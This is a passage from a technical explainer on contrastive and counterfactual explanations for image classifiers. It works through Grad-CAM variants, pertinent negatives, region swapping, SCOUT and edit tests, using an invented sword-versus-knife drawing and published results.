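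That is much weaker than a counterfactual statement. Suppose the guard in the invented drawing had a knife score of −3 instead of 1, so that it counted against the knife. The four patches would then average 0.25 for knife and, as before, 2.5 for sword. The negated knife map would correctly highlight the guard. If blank paper scores 0 for both classes, erasing the guard would raise the knife score to 1.0. But the sword score would fall only to 2.0, so the drawing would still be labelled a sword. The negated map concerns only one class score, while the label depends on all of them. It also covers only removal, so it doesn't show what would happen if somebody drew a knife's tip in place of the sword's.

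Even the claim about removal is a prediction from slopes. Selvaraju and his co-authors compared ordinary Grad-CAM maps with how the class score changed when they covered patches of 2,510 images. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both put the regions in the same order, was 0.254. That was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for the pixel-level map and two other methods, but Grad-CAM's maps were still a rough guide to how covering a region affects the score.

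### Starting from the margin

A more direct approach is to include the counter class before drawing the map. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) introduced Contrast-CAM, which does this using the loss, the quantity that training reduces. If a network has classified an image as $P$, Contrast-CAM computes what the loss would be if the correct label were $Q$. It then passes the gradient of that loss back to the last convolutional layer and uses it to weight the feature maps, much as Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a class score.

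The loss is cross-entropy, which for a target class $Q$ is

$$J(P,Q) = -\log p_Q = \log\sum_j e^{s_j} - s_Q$$

If $P$ has almost all the probability, the sum is close to $e^{s_P}$, so $J$ is close to $s_P - s_Q$. For a confident network, then, Contrast-CAM is roughly Grad-CAM applied to this margin.

When the network is unsure, the map also reflects classes other than the two being compared. The slope of $J$ with respect to a class score $s_i$ is $p_i$, except for $Q$, where it is $p_Q - 1$. If the probabilities are 0.5 for sword, 0.3 for knife and 0.2 for umbrella, the three scores have weights of 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. Evidence for an umbrella would then contribute to a map that is supposed to show why the drawing is a sword rather than a knife, so the map is closer to showing why the drawing is not a knife.

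For the spoonbill, the contrastive map against "flamingo" highlights the spoonbill's neck. It doesn't show a flamingo's neck, so the reader has to know already what one looks like.

A second example uses a photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat. The map for why the network chose "bullmastiff" over "boxer", a similar breed, highlights the dog's snout. Prabhushankar and colleagues also drew the maps for all 999 other classes in ImageNet and found that most were the same, because the dog's face distinguishes a bullmastiff equally well from a golf ball and a minibus. A contrastive question is therefore most informative when the counter class is a close rival. When they set $Q$ to bullmastiff as well, the map highlighted the cat, which kept the network from being certain.

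The method also works for networks that output a number. One such network gave a compressed photograph of a lighthouse a quality score of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method highlighted distortion in the lighthouse to explain why the score was not 0.75. It highlighted the cliff and parts of the sky as well to explain why the score was not 1.

All of this is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it numerically. Readers judge the maps by whether they match what people know about boxers or flamingos, and a map could match that knowledge without being faithful to the network.

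Finer-CAM makes the comparison explicit, and Zhang and colleagues measured the results. It replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to compare. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and setting it to 1 gives the map of the margin. The default uses $\gamma = 0.6$ and averages over the three most similar classes. In the invented sword example, $\gamma = 0.6$ would leave the blade with $2 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0.8$ points in the sword's favour, although the blade contributes nothing to the margin. The default map is therefore a compromise between "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?"

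To test it, they hid the 5% of pixels that scored highest on each map and computed

$$RD = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

where the star marks a probability after hiding. A large value means that the class in question lost more probability than its closest rival did. On a set of photographs of 525 kinds of bird, switching from Grad-CAM to Finer-CAM raised the figure from 0.174 to 0.192. Across two other base methods and two other sets of images, the change was in the same direction every time, though always small.

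The measure can give a high value to a region that contains everything the two classes share. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.95 and its rival 0.02, hiding the whole bird could reduce both to nearly zero and produce a value of 0.93. Measuring the change in the margin between the two scores would avoid this, because removing equal amounts of evidence from both leaves the margin unchanged.

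### Subtracting one map from another

Someone who already has heatmaps for both classes may prefer to subtract one from the other. This is exact when class scores add up over patches, as in BagNet, because the patch differences average to the margin, as they did in the invented sword example. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) uses such difference maps to train classifiers that choose between two classes, and notes that the difference decides the label.

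The subtraction has to come before any tidying of the maps for display, which is why *Divisive Decisions* rescales only afterwards. Take the invented sword again, and divide each map by its own highest value, as display software might:

| Patch | True difference (sword − knife) | Difference after rescaling each map |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 4 | 0.5 |
| Blade | 0 | −0.6 |
| Guard | 1 | −0.1 |
| Handle | 0 | −0.3 |

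The tip still favours the sword, but the guard has changed sides, and the blade now appears to be strong evidence for a knife.

ReLU causes a similar problem. If a region scores −1 for sword and −3 for knife, it favours sword by 2 points, but ReLU sets both scores to zero and the difference disappears. This is why Zhang and co-authors warn that subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps does not give the same result as Finer-CAM, which subtracts first.

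In other networks the result is approximate even if the subtraction comes first. ResNet-50 also averages its last feature maps and then applies one set of weights, so its margin splits exactly over the cells of the last grid. But each cell's value can depend on nearly the entire picture. The value of the cell over the tip may depend partly on the guard, so the exact split over cells is only an approximate split over regions of the drawing.

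In networks such as VGG-16, which have further layers after the last grid, the difference map no longer sums to the margin. Suppose, as before, that the tip and the guard add 2 points to the sword score only in combination. This term is $2tg$, where $t$ and $g$ are their strengths and both equal 1. The slope for each is 2, so multiplying slope by strength gives them 4 points in total instead of 2. If the knife score has no such term, the difference map overstates the margin by 2 points. In any network, the sword slope minus the knife slope is still exactly the slope of the margin, so the error comes from treating slopes as shares of the score.

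*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) shows how wrong such shares can be. It tested a VGG-type network that could not use roughly the bottom quarter of its input, so nothing there could affect any class score or the difference between two scores. Every Grad-CAM-type method it tested except HiResCAM still highlighted the unused part to some extent.

### A contrast in two stages

Even approximate subtraction can be useful. The method of Xie and colleagues selects which classes are sensible to compare before subtracting their maps. One of their photographs shows a cello on the right and a guitar on the left, and the network's leading classes were cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). Cello and violin are competing labels for the object on the right, and the other three compete for the object on the left. Contrasting "cello"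 with all four at once therefore mixes up where the cello is with why the network labels it a cello.

To find the rivals, they ran the classifier on its training images and grouped labels that often appeared together among its top choices. The explanation of a new picture then has two stages. The first contrasts the groups, and separates the right side of the photograph from the left. The second contrasts the classes within a group, using

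$$\hat H_c = \text{ReLU}\,[H_c - H_{\text{rest}}]$$

and keeping only the area that the first stage marked for that group. $H_c$ is an ordinary heatmap for class $c$, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is one for the other classes in its group, treated as a single class. For "cello" against "violin", the second map highlights the bottom of the instrument's body. In the opposite direction it highlights the middle of the strings.

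The formula clips the result, so each map shows only the evidence on one side. When Grad-CAM produces the ordinary maps, the second stage also uses an earlier layer of the network to get finer detail, as the supplement by Xie and colleagues explains. The weights at that layer are gradients, and several layers still lie between it and the output, so the differences need not add up to the margin. Experiments are therefore needed to judge whether the maps are any good.

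The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks. For each map, Xie and his co-authors deleted pixels in order of importance and tracked the product $P(c)\,(1 - P(\text{rivals}))$, which should fall quickly if the map highlights what separates the class from its rivals. With ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, the area under this curve was 0.00754 for ordinary maps and 0.00578 for the two-stage maps, about 23% lower. Subtracting maps without first grouping the classes gave 0.00719, so most of the reduction came with the grouping. The product has the same weakness as Zhang's measure, because it also falls if the deletion destroys the object and lowers the probability of every rival too.

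They also ran a user study with 120 students, half postgraduates who had trained image networks and half first-year undergraduates who had not. After a practice round that showed the correct answers, each participant had to match two heatmaps to two easily confused labels, such as ambulance and police van. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Group | Separate maps | One-stage contrast | Two-stage contrast |
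|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Undergraduates | 40% | 51% | 75% |

(The one-stage method in this study was SCOUT, an earlier technique that multiplies one map by the inverse of the other.)

People did no better than chance with separate maps, which confirms that the resemblance is a practical problem that isn't limited to a few images. The two-stage maps differed in ways that people could learn. In the ambulance example, one map highlighted a red cross and the other did not. But a participant could match the maps correctly just by noticing that "ambulance" maps tend to be bright on the side of the vehicle.

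### Comparing an image with a group of images

The methods so far compare two class scores for a single picture. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the picture with a reference group of other pictures. To ask why a drawing was not classified as a knife, one would use pictures of knives as the reference group.

Li and co-authors motivate this with the example of a student who failed a language test. The pass-or-fail prediction depends mainly on writing, so a gradient identifies writing as the important feature. But this student writes as well as the average student who passed, and falls short in reading. DiffCAM would identify reading, because that is where the student differs from those who passed.

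The calculation starts by averaging each feature map over the picture, which gives a list of numbers $z$. It does the same for every picture in the reference group and takes the group's mean, $\hat\mu$. It then looks for weights that put the new picture as far as possible from the mean, relative to how much the group itself varies:

$$J(w) = \frac{(w^T z - w^T\hat\mu)^2}{\sum_i (w^T \hat z_i - w^T\hat\mu)^2} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w^* = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu)$$

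$S_v$ describes how the group's numbers vary together. If they varied independently, each feature map's weight would be its distance from the group's mean divided by its variation within the group. A feature that all knives share and this drawing lacks would get a large negative weight, and one that varies widely among knives would get a small weight. The heatmap is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight.

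On handwritten digits, the map that compares a 9 with the zeros highlights the bottom of the 9. An image can also be compared with its own class. For zeros that the network misread, mostly as sixes, a comparison with other zeros highlights breaks in the loop and stray curves.

The main numerical test of contrast used bird photographs with annotated parts, where the right answer was the set of parts that differ between two species. On most measures, DiffCAM's strongest competitor was GALORE, from *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023). For pairs of similar species, DiffCAM's precision (roughly, how much of what it marked belonged to parts that differ) was 0.61, against 0.60 for GALORE. Its recall, the share of the differing parts that it found, was 0.17, against 0.16. For randomly chosen species, precision was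 0.83 against 0.81 and recall was 0.15 against 0.09, so even DiffCAM missed most of the differences in both cases.

This test measures agreement with human annotators. If two species differ in the beak but the network separates them by the wing, a faithful map would score badly. The same applies to the paper's chest X-ray test, where DiffCAM located signs of pneumonia slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.492 against 0.467, on a scale where 1 is perfect). In a test that measures faithfulness more directly, Li and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the predicted probability fell. DiffCAM did about as well as existing methods.

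A more basic reservation is that DiffCAM's weights depend on the feature maps but not on the class scores. Li and his co-authors count this as an advantage, because the method then works on networks without class labels. But suppose this sword has a wrapped handle and all the knives in the reference group have plain ones. DiffCAM could highlight the handle even if the last layer gave the wrapping no weight for either class. The map would correctly show how the drawing differs from knives in the network's features, but that difference would have played no part in the choice of "sword".

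### What a contrastive map supports

If a good map of the margin between the sword and knife scores is bright at the tip, it supports the statement "Something at the tip raised the sword score more than the knife score." This follows from arithmetic in a network like BagNet, but it is an estimate in most others. The estimate is more believable if hiding the tip reduces the margin more than hiding other parts of similar size does.

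The reader still has to name what the map highlights. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) goes beyond regions, explaining choices between pairs of classes through automatically extracted concepts. Someone would normally still have to look at examples of each concept to name it.

The map also doesn't show that a different tip would have produced a different label. Vermeire and Martens took 100 cat photographs and removed the segments that two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, ranked as most important. They removed as many segments from each photograph as their own search had needed to change its class. The class changed in 48.7% of cases with LIME's choices and 61.9% with SHAP's. Both methods rank segments for one class at a time, so a contrastive map might well do better. The deletion tests of Finer-CAM, the two-stage method and DiffCAM don't settle this, because they measure how far probabilities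 move rather than how often the label changes. All of these experiments remove something from the picture, whereas testing "had a straight edge met a curved one" requires drawing the corner.

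## How can an explanation point to a feature that is missing from the image?

The explanation "It is not a knife, because no straight edge meets a curved one" refers to a corner that is missing from the drawing. A knife heatmap can show that the tip is weak evidence for a knife (its knife score was only 1 in the invented example), but it can't show what a high-scoring tip would look like. The person who wrote the explanation knew about the corner from knives they had seen elsewhere.

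Researchers have tried to find what counts as evidence for the counter class for the network itself by searching for ink that would change the label if added, copying regions into the image from a picture of the counter class, and marking the relevant region on such a picture.

### Adding ink until the label changes

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrowed the idea of a "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but a doctor will probably diagnose flu if the patient has no sputum or chills. These absent symptoms are pertinent negatives because the diagnosis depends on their absence. For an image classifier, a pertinent negative is a small addition to the picture that would change the predicted class.

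Suppose the network assigns picture $x_0$ to class $t_0$. Let $m(x)$ be the score of $t_0$ minus the highest score of any other class. The method looks for the addition $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\,\max\{m(x_0+\delta),\,-\kappa\} \;+\; \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \;+\; \gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-AE(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

- The part weighted by $c$ is the margin over the strongest rival. It falls as the addition helps that rival, and stops falling once the rival leads by $\kappa$, so there is no reward for overshooting.
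- The two middle terms penalise the amount of ink. The one weighted by $\beta$ pushes most pixels of $\delta$ to exactly zero, which confines the addition to a few places, and the squared term discourages large changes to any one pixel.
- $AE$ is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs digits well and other shapes badly, so the last term penalises additions that make the picture look unlike a digit.

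The search may only add ink to the background. It adjusts $\delta$ by gradient descent in 1,000 small steps, setting tiny pixel values to zero as it goes. If the label never changes, it multiplies $c$ by ten and starts again. It keeps the smallest addition that changed the label.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried this on a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. For one 3, the search found a small horizontal line at the top that would have made the network classify it as a 5. The explanation is that the digit is a 3 because its strokes are present and that line is absent. For a 4, the missing feature was a horizontal line that would have turned it into a 9. Layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to the same 4, marked a small curve at the upper left as evidence against a 4. That curve was already in the image, and the heatmap did not show the missing line.

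The autoencoder makes the additions easier to recognise. With it, the line that turns the 4 into a 9 is more pronounced, and a 0 that becomes an 8 gets extra ink on its lower loop so that the two loops match. This extra ink makes the picture easier for the autoencoder to reconstruct, but it isn't needed to change the label, since the additions found without the autoencoder also changed the label every time. So when a missing feature looks clear to a reader, part of that clarity may come from the autoencoder rather than the classifier. Leaving the autoencoder out also has a drawback, because the search then differs from an adversarial attack mainly in that it can't erase ink.

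That restriction could be a serious problem for the sword example. Changing the sword's tip into a knife's tip probably requires erasing a curve as well as drawing a straight edge. If so, the search can't find the corner that the sentence describes, and would have to return some other addition.

The search also determines the counter class, because $m$ compares $t_0$ with the strongest rival. Dhurandhar and colleagues give an example from a network that sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice could have moved in either direction, but high risk was closer, so the search returned the fact that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties. That explains why the invoice was not high risk, but someone who asked why it was not low risk would need a different missing feature. To ask about knives in particular, one would have to replace the strongest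 rival's score with the knife score.

Experts who reviewed 45 of the invoices accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. Those features already had names, such as "the vendor has a registered business number". In a drawing, the search returns a few pixels, and a person still has to name the feature they form.

### Copying from a picture of the counter class

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) copy pieces of a second image into the first rather than drawing anything new. The network already assigns this second image, called the distractor, to the counter class.

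The copying takes place in the feature maps of a late layer, where each cell of the grid holds a list of numbers. In their VGG-16 the grid is 7 cells wide and 7 high. If $f(I)$ is the grid for the original picture and $f(I')$ the grid for the distractor, the edited grid is

$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a\circ P f(I')$$

Here $a$ has one entry per cell, which is 1 if the cell is to change and 0 if it stays. $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells, so that any of them can go anywhere. The aim is to find the fewest changes that make the network output the counter class. Checking every combination would take far too long, so the search goes one swap at a time:

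1. Try replacing each cell of the picture with each cell of the distractor. With a 7 by 7 grid, that makes 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps.
2. Keep the swap that raises the probability of the counter class the most.
3. Repeat with the remaining cells until the counter class overtakes the original one.

If the distractor is a drawing of a knife, this search could replace the sword's tip with the knife's. This would add a straight edge meeting a curved one, taken from an actual picture, and remove the sword's curve.

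To turn a 3 into a 5, the first swap replaced the upper curve of the 3 with the horizontal stroke of the 5. This stroke is close to the line that the pertinent-negative search found, which isn't very surprising because a 3 and a 5 differ in so few ways. In another pair, a swap filled an empty area with the left-hand stroke of a 4. The method can also help explain mistakes. A network mislabelled a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird in a photograph where the red spot on the wing was hard to see. When Goyal and colleagues set the correct class as the target, the method copied in a red spot from another blackbird.

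One swap is usually not enough to change the label. Digits needed 2.67 swaps on average. Birds needed 5.3 when the counter class was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. Most of the published examples show only the first swap, so they support the claim that a different beak would have moved the network's output closer to "cormorant", but not that it would have changed the label.

The choice of distractor has only a modest effect on the location of the first swap. When Goyal and colleagues changed the distractor but kept the counter class, the first swap fell on the same cell of the original picture 78% of the time. When they changed the counter class, agreement dropped to 42%, as expected if the explanation depends on which counter class is asked about. These figures measure only the location of the swap, and the content of the new cell can still differ. For example, two knife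 images could both lead to a swap at the sword's tip, with one supplying a straight edge and the other a notch.

The boxes in the published examples also make the swaps look more precise than they are. Each cell can depend on nearly the whole picture, so a cell over the knife's tip may carry information about the handle. The edited grid might also be one that no drawing could produce. In that case, the new label is evidence of how the later layers of the network behave, but not of how the whole network would label a redrawn sword.

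### Swapping like for like

This search can replace one body part with a different one. In one example from Goyal and colleagues, the distractor's long legs replace the bird's head, a swap that is hard to turn into a sentence about a missing feature.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, added a reward for matching parts. Each swap now maximises

$$\log p_Q(I^*) + \lambda \log \mathcal{L}_s$$

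where $p_Q$ is the probability of the counter class and $\mathcal{L}_s$ measures how likely the two cells are to show the same part. This measure comes from a separate network, trained without class labels, whose features tend to group wings with wings and legs with legs. The search also draws on several distractor pictures, because a single one may hide the useful part or show it from an awkward angle. To save time, it tests only the 10% of swaps whose cells match best. The supplement by Vandenhende and colleagues even attaches short phrases to some swaps, such as "Add grey color to the wing".

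The separate network affects which swap the reader sees, but not the classifier's predictions. Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations therefore remain faithful, which is right for any given swap. But if the classifier would switch most readily when legs replace a head, a developer might want to know, and a rule that favours matching parts makes that harder to discover.

Two cells can also match because both show leaves or sky. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, try to keep the search on the object. They use Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, to separate the bird from its background. They then multiply this outline by a heatmap for the predicted class:

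$$M_{\text{sem}} = S_q \circ M_c$$

The mask $S_q$ is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and $M_c$ is the heatmap. The search tries the remaining cells in descending order of their $M_{\text{sem}}$ values, stopping at a threshold. It uses only distractor cells that lie on a bird. It then keeps the most similar pairs and tests them until the label changes.

Zhang, Yin and Lee compared the approaches on photographs of 200 bird species, using ResNet-50 and continuing until the label changed:

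| Method | Swapped cells contain an annotated body part | Both cells contain the same part | Average swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original region swapping (2019) | 50.9% | 6.8% | 3.5 |
| With matching parts (2022) | 60.3% | 30.2% | 3.2 |
| With outlines and ranking (2025) | 61.9% | 29.1% | 3.0 |

Most of the improvement in matching came in 2022, but the figure was still low after that. The measure is strict, though, because the annotators marked each part with a single point, and a cell that shows half a wing can miss that point. The 2025 method's main advantage is speed. In one comparison, adding the ranking step to the similarity rule roughly halved the running time.

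A strict threshold on the ranking makes the search faster, but it found a label-changing set of swaps for 2,413 pictures, compared with 4,407 when the search considered every cell. The threshold that Zhang, Yin and Lee chose lost none in the same test. They also acknowledge that relying on an outside segmentation model adds complexity and may make the method itself harder to interpret.

The search also can't add a missing feature outside the object, because $M_{\text{sem}}$ is zero there. The experiments used birds and dogs, where one species' beak or ear can usually replace another's, but in a line drawing a missing stroke often belongs on empty paper. The left-hand stroke that made a digit more like a 4 went into an empty area that a tight outline of the original digit would have excluded. Ranking cells by the heatmap for "sword" has a similar bias, because the search starts with places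 that already contain evidence for a sword.

### Marking the feature on a second picture

*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) marks one region on the original picture and another on a picture of the counter class, without swapping them, and leaves the viewer to compare the two.

Each region comes from multiplying three maps:

$$d(P,Q) = a(h_P)\cdot \bar a(h_Q)\cdot a(s)$$

The explanation is the product of three heatmaps, so it is high only where all three are high. The first is the heatmap for the predicted class. The second is the heatmap for the counter class, inverted by subtracting each value from the map's maximum, so that it is high where there is little evidence for the counter class. The third shows which regions contribute to the network's confidence, which is most simply measured by its highest class probability.

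We can try this on the invented sword, leaving out the confidence map. The sword scores for tip, blade, guard and handle are 5, 2, 2 and 1, and the knife scores are 1, 2, 1 and 1. Inverting the knife scores gives 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the products are 5, 0, 2 and 1. The tip has the highest product and the blade has 0, as it should. But the handle has a product of 1 even though it adds nothing to the margin, so the product is only a rough substitute for the difference between the scores.

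Wang and Vasconcelos added the confidence map because the heatmaps for two similar classes overlap so much that the first two maps alone produce a blurred result. They got their best results when the confidence score came from a separate network trained to predict which images are hard for the classifier. In that case, as with the autoencoder, the clearer explanation depends partly on a network other than the classifier.

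A single map of this kind still shows only what the original picture has. To show what it lacks, the method takes a picture $x^c$ of the counter class and reverses the roles:

$$\big(d(P,Q)\text{ on } x,\;\; d(Q,P)\text{ on } x^c\big)$$

On the sword drawing, the first map would mark a feature that favours "sword" but not "knife". On a knife drawing, the second would mark a feature that favours "knife" but not "sword", such as the corner where a straight edge meets a curved one. In an albatross example, the two maps highlight the throat and bill. The Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while the sooty albatross has a black throat and bill.

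SCOUT is fast because it involves no search. On VGG-16 it explained 26.5 images a second, against 0.02 for the method of Goyal and colleagues. When two species were similar, a larger share of the parts SCOUT marked also differed between them (0.64, against 0.56 for Goyal's method). However, in a later comparison using ResNet-50, Zhang, Yin and Lee found that SCOUT's regions contained an annotated body part 43.0% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the first swap made by Goyal's method.

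Wang and Vasconcelos call their pairs of maps counterfactual explanations, but the method never puts the marked part of the knife into the drawing of the sword, so it doesn't test whether the label would change, or even whether the knife score would rise. In the terms used here, the pair supports a contrastive statement and suggests an edit to test for a counterfactual one.

### Teaching people with the explanations

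If these explanations show people a feature they had overlooked, people should get better at telling classes apart. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student used nine training pictures to learn to distinguish two bird species, then classified five more pictures from memory. After a wrong answer in training, some students saw the matched regions from the swapping method, some saw a Grad-CAM map, and some learned only that they were wrong.

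Average accuracy in the test was 78.77% with the matched regions, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 71.09% with no explanation. The evidence that the matched regions improved accuracy is weak. The method's designers report a difference between matched regions and no explanation at a confidence level of 87%, but between matched regions and Grad-CAM at only 51%, and they say the second comparison needs further study. In a smaller trial with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the explanations and 61.7% without.

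Wang and Vasconcelos thought that the students might have learned from parts of the pictures outside the boxes. In their own experiment, they darkened everything except the marked regions. They also chose a harder pair of birds, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which cannot be told apart by colour alone. Learners first tried to classify 20 pictures, and every learner chose "Don't know". They then studied ten pairs of birds with explanations and classified 20 pictures without help.

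| What the learners saw | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Regions chosen by SCOUT | 95% |
| Whole pictures | 77% |
| Randomly chosen regions | 60% |

The comparison with random regions matters most because it shows that darkening most of the picture doesn't help by itself. The highlighted regions evidently contained something useful for telling these two species apart, but one pair of species is limited evidence for a general claim.

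Neither experiment tests whether the explanations are faithful. If a classifier told the warblers apart by the leaves they usually sit among, a faithful explanation would mark the leaves, and learners would probably do worse.

### Which missing features count?

An obvious objection to all explanations of this kind is that infinitely many features are missing from any picture. The sword has no wheels, feathers or second handle, but nobody would cite its lack of wheels as the reason it is not a knife.

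The usual reply is that a missing feature counts only if adding it would change the decision. Dhurandhar and colleagues say they want a minimal set of features that separates the picture from the closest other class, not a list of everything absent. This test rules out the wheels, provided the question names a counter class for which they are irrelevant. Adding wheels might turn the drawing into a cart, so their absence could help explain why it is not a cart, but adding them would hardly turn it into a knife. The set must also be minimal, because otherwise the corner and the wheels together would count as a missing feature even when adding the corner alone was enough to change the decision.

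The reply still leaves too many candidates in some cases. Suppose a corner at the tip would change the label to "knife", and so would a row of rivets on the handle. Both additions pass the test, and neither contains the other. Choosing the smaller one gives a single answer, but which one is smaller depends on how we measure size. The pertinent-negative search measures the amount of ink added, which favours a few dots over a long edge. Region swapping counts cells, so a rivet and an entire tip could count as the same size. Neither measure closely matches what a person would regard as one feature. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept that when two classes are very different, such as a microwave and an airplane, the pertinent negatives are likely to be so numerous that they would overwhelm the reader.

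The reply is too strict in other cases. The invented drawing scores 2.5 for sword and 1.25 for knife. Suppose the missing corner and rivets would each add 0.75 to the knife score without changing the sword score. Adding either one alone would raise the knife score only to 2.0, leaving the decision at sword, but adding both would raise it to 2.75 and change the decision to knife. The statement "had there been a corner, it would have been a knife" is therefore false. Yet the corner would close more than half of the gap between the two scores, so it would be odd to call its absence irrelevant.

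The word "because" doesn't show whether adding the corner would have changed the label or only reduced the margin. Even if it would have changed the label, other changes might also have been enough. "A corner at the tip would have been enough" is therefore more accurate than "because there is no corner", which suggests that no other change would have worked.

Matching parts is a sensible way to narrow the choice. It rules out comparing a tip with a row of rivets, and comparing the sword's tip with a knife's tip fits Lipton's difference model. The handle might still offer a rival explanation.

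Using many distractors could further narrow down what is missing. Someone could run the swapping search separately with, say, fifty drawings of knives and look at the cells it copies to the sword's tip. If nearly all of them show a straight edge meeting a curved one, that corner is a plausible description of what is missing. If some show a notch and others a blunt end, the writer probably mentioned the corner only because they happened to remember it about knives.

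## Does the decision change when the named feature is changed?

Even if nearly all of those fifty knives have a straight edge meeting a curved one at the tip, "had there been such a corner, the network would have labelled it a knife" is still a prediction. The way to check it is to draw the corner and run the network again. This is an edit test, and a careful one has four steps:

1. Name the feature precisely enough that a second person could tell whether a drawing has it.
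2. Change that feature and leave the rest of the drawing alone.
3. Run the classifier on the new drawing, and record the class scores as well as the label.
4. Make equally large edits elsewhere in the original drawing, and run the classifier on those too.

The fourth step is to edit the handle and the guard as a control. If redrawing the tip alters 200 pixels, these edits should alter about 200 as well. Without the control edits, a network that changes its answer after any edit to the drawing would seem to confirm every explanation.

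| After redrawing the tip | After equal edits elsewhere | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The label becomes knife | The label stays sword | The counterfactual statement is true for this edit |
| The label becomes knife | The label often changes too | The network is sensitive to edits in general, and the tip may not be special |
| The label stays sword, but the margin over knife shrinks a lot | The margin hardly moves | The tip counts towards "sword rather than knife", but the counterfactual statement is false |
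| The label becomes umbrella | The label stays sword | The tip mattered for "sword", but the drawing would not have been a knife |
| Neither the label nor the margin moves much | The same | The feature or its name is wrong, or another feature does the same job |

In the invented example, giving the sword a knife's tip moved the margin from 1.25 to −0.5, which changed the label. This doesn't show which half of the original sentence is right, because a knife's tip both lacks one of the sword's curves and has a corner where a straight edge meets a curved one. Two smaller edits can separate these differences. The first straightens both edges of the sword's tip, which removes the curves without making that corner. The second straightens only one edge, which makes the corner and keeps a curve. If only the second edit produces "knife", the corner matters. If both do, losing a curve may have been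 enough.

One successful drawing also shows only that one particular corner changes the decision. Someone who wants to write "a corner" in the counterfactual statement should test corners at several angles and on both sides of the blade.

### Removing segments until the label changes

It is easier to automate the test if the edits only remove things. The method of Vermeire and Martens does this using nothing but the picture and the classifier's outputs. Software first divides the picture into segments by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The search then works like this:

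1. Remove each segment on its own and run the classifier. If the label changes, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the segment whose removal lowered the predicted class's score the most, and try removing each of the others along with it.
3. Keep extending whichever combination has lowered the score the most so far, even if that means going back to a smaller one, until the label changes.

If $C$ is the classifier, $I$ the picture and $c$ its original label, the aim is a set of segments $E$ such that

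$$C(I \setminus E) \neq c \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(I \setminus E') = c \;\text{ for every smaller } E' \subset E$$

The first condition requires that removing the whole set of segments changes the label, and the second requires that removing only part of the set does not. The method is therefore meant to keep the number of segments low, not the number of pixels, so a large segment counts the same as a small one.

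One photograph of a chihuahua had 37 segments, which makes about 137 billion combinations, too many to try. The search needed at least 73 runs of the classifier to find two segments that changed the label.

A second version of the search looks for segments whose removal changes the prediction to a chosen counter class. At each step, it extends the combination of segments for which the counter class's score minus the predicted class's score is highest. With "French bulldog" as the counter class, removing segments near a chihuahua's nose was enough to change the prediction. The search consistently selected the muzzle and nose in images of 100 randomly chosen chihuahuas. It also selected the nose when Vermeire and Martens started from a French bulldog, with "chihuahua" as the counter class.

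The method was also tested on 2,121 photographs that the network had mislabelled, with the correct class as the counter class. The search reached the correct label within 15 seconds for 86% of them. For revolvers that the network had labelled pencil sharpeners, the search removed the cylinder. The failures often involved pictures with several objects. In a photograph that the network had labelled "desktop computer", the software removed everything except the computer mouse, and the network labelled the result "fly".

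None of this tests the effect of adding a missing feature. Vermeire and Martens excluded additions because pasting a zebra into any picture can make the network output "zebra". That objection is fair for whole animals but weaker for a corner. The chihuahua result supports "without that nose, the network would have labelled it a French bulldog", but it doesn't show whether a French bulldog's nose would have had the same effect.

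### Features that depend on one another

The search runs the classifier again after every removal because a segment's importance can depend on which other segments remain in the image. A heatmap that marks a dog's eyes and nose doesn't show whether the nose would still matter if the eyes were removed.

A later and broader version of the comparison with LIME and SHAP gives an idea of how common this is. It used 200 photographs from 20 classes, and added a third ranking, occlusion, which removes each segment alone and orders the segments by how far the score falls. As in their test on cat photographs, Vermeire and Martens removed as many top-ranked segments as their own search had needed:

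| Ranking | Label changed, all photographs | Label changed, where the search needed more than one segment |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| SHAP | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| Occlusion | 35.5% | 15.8% |

The comparison favours their search because it stops only when the label changes and also sets how many segments the rankings may remove. But the drop for occlusion still shows that measuring each segment alone is a poor guide to which segments to remove together.

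In the earlier example, a sword's tip and guard raise the score only in combination, so erasing either one removes the whole increase. Two edit tests, one on each part, would therefore identify different parts as decisive, and the explanations "because of the tip" and "because of the guard" would both be true.

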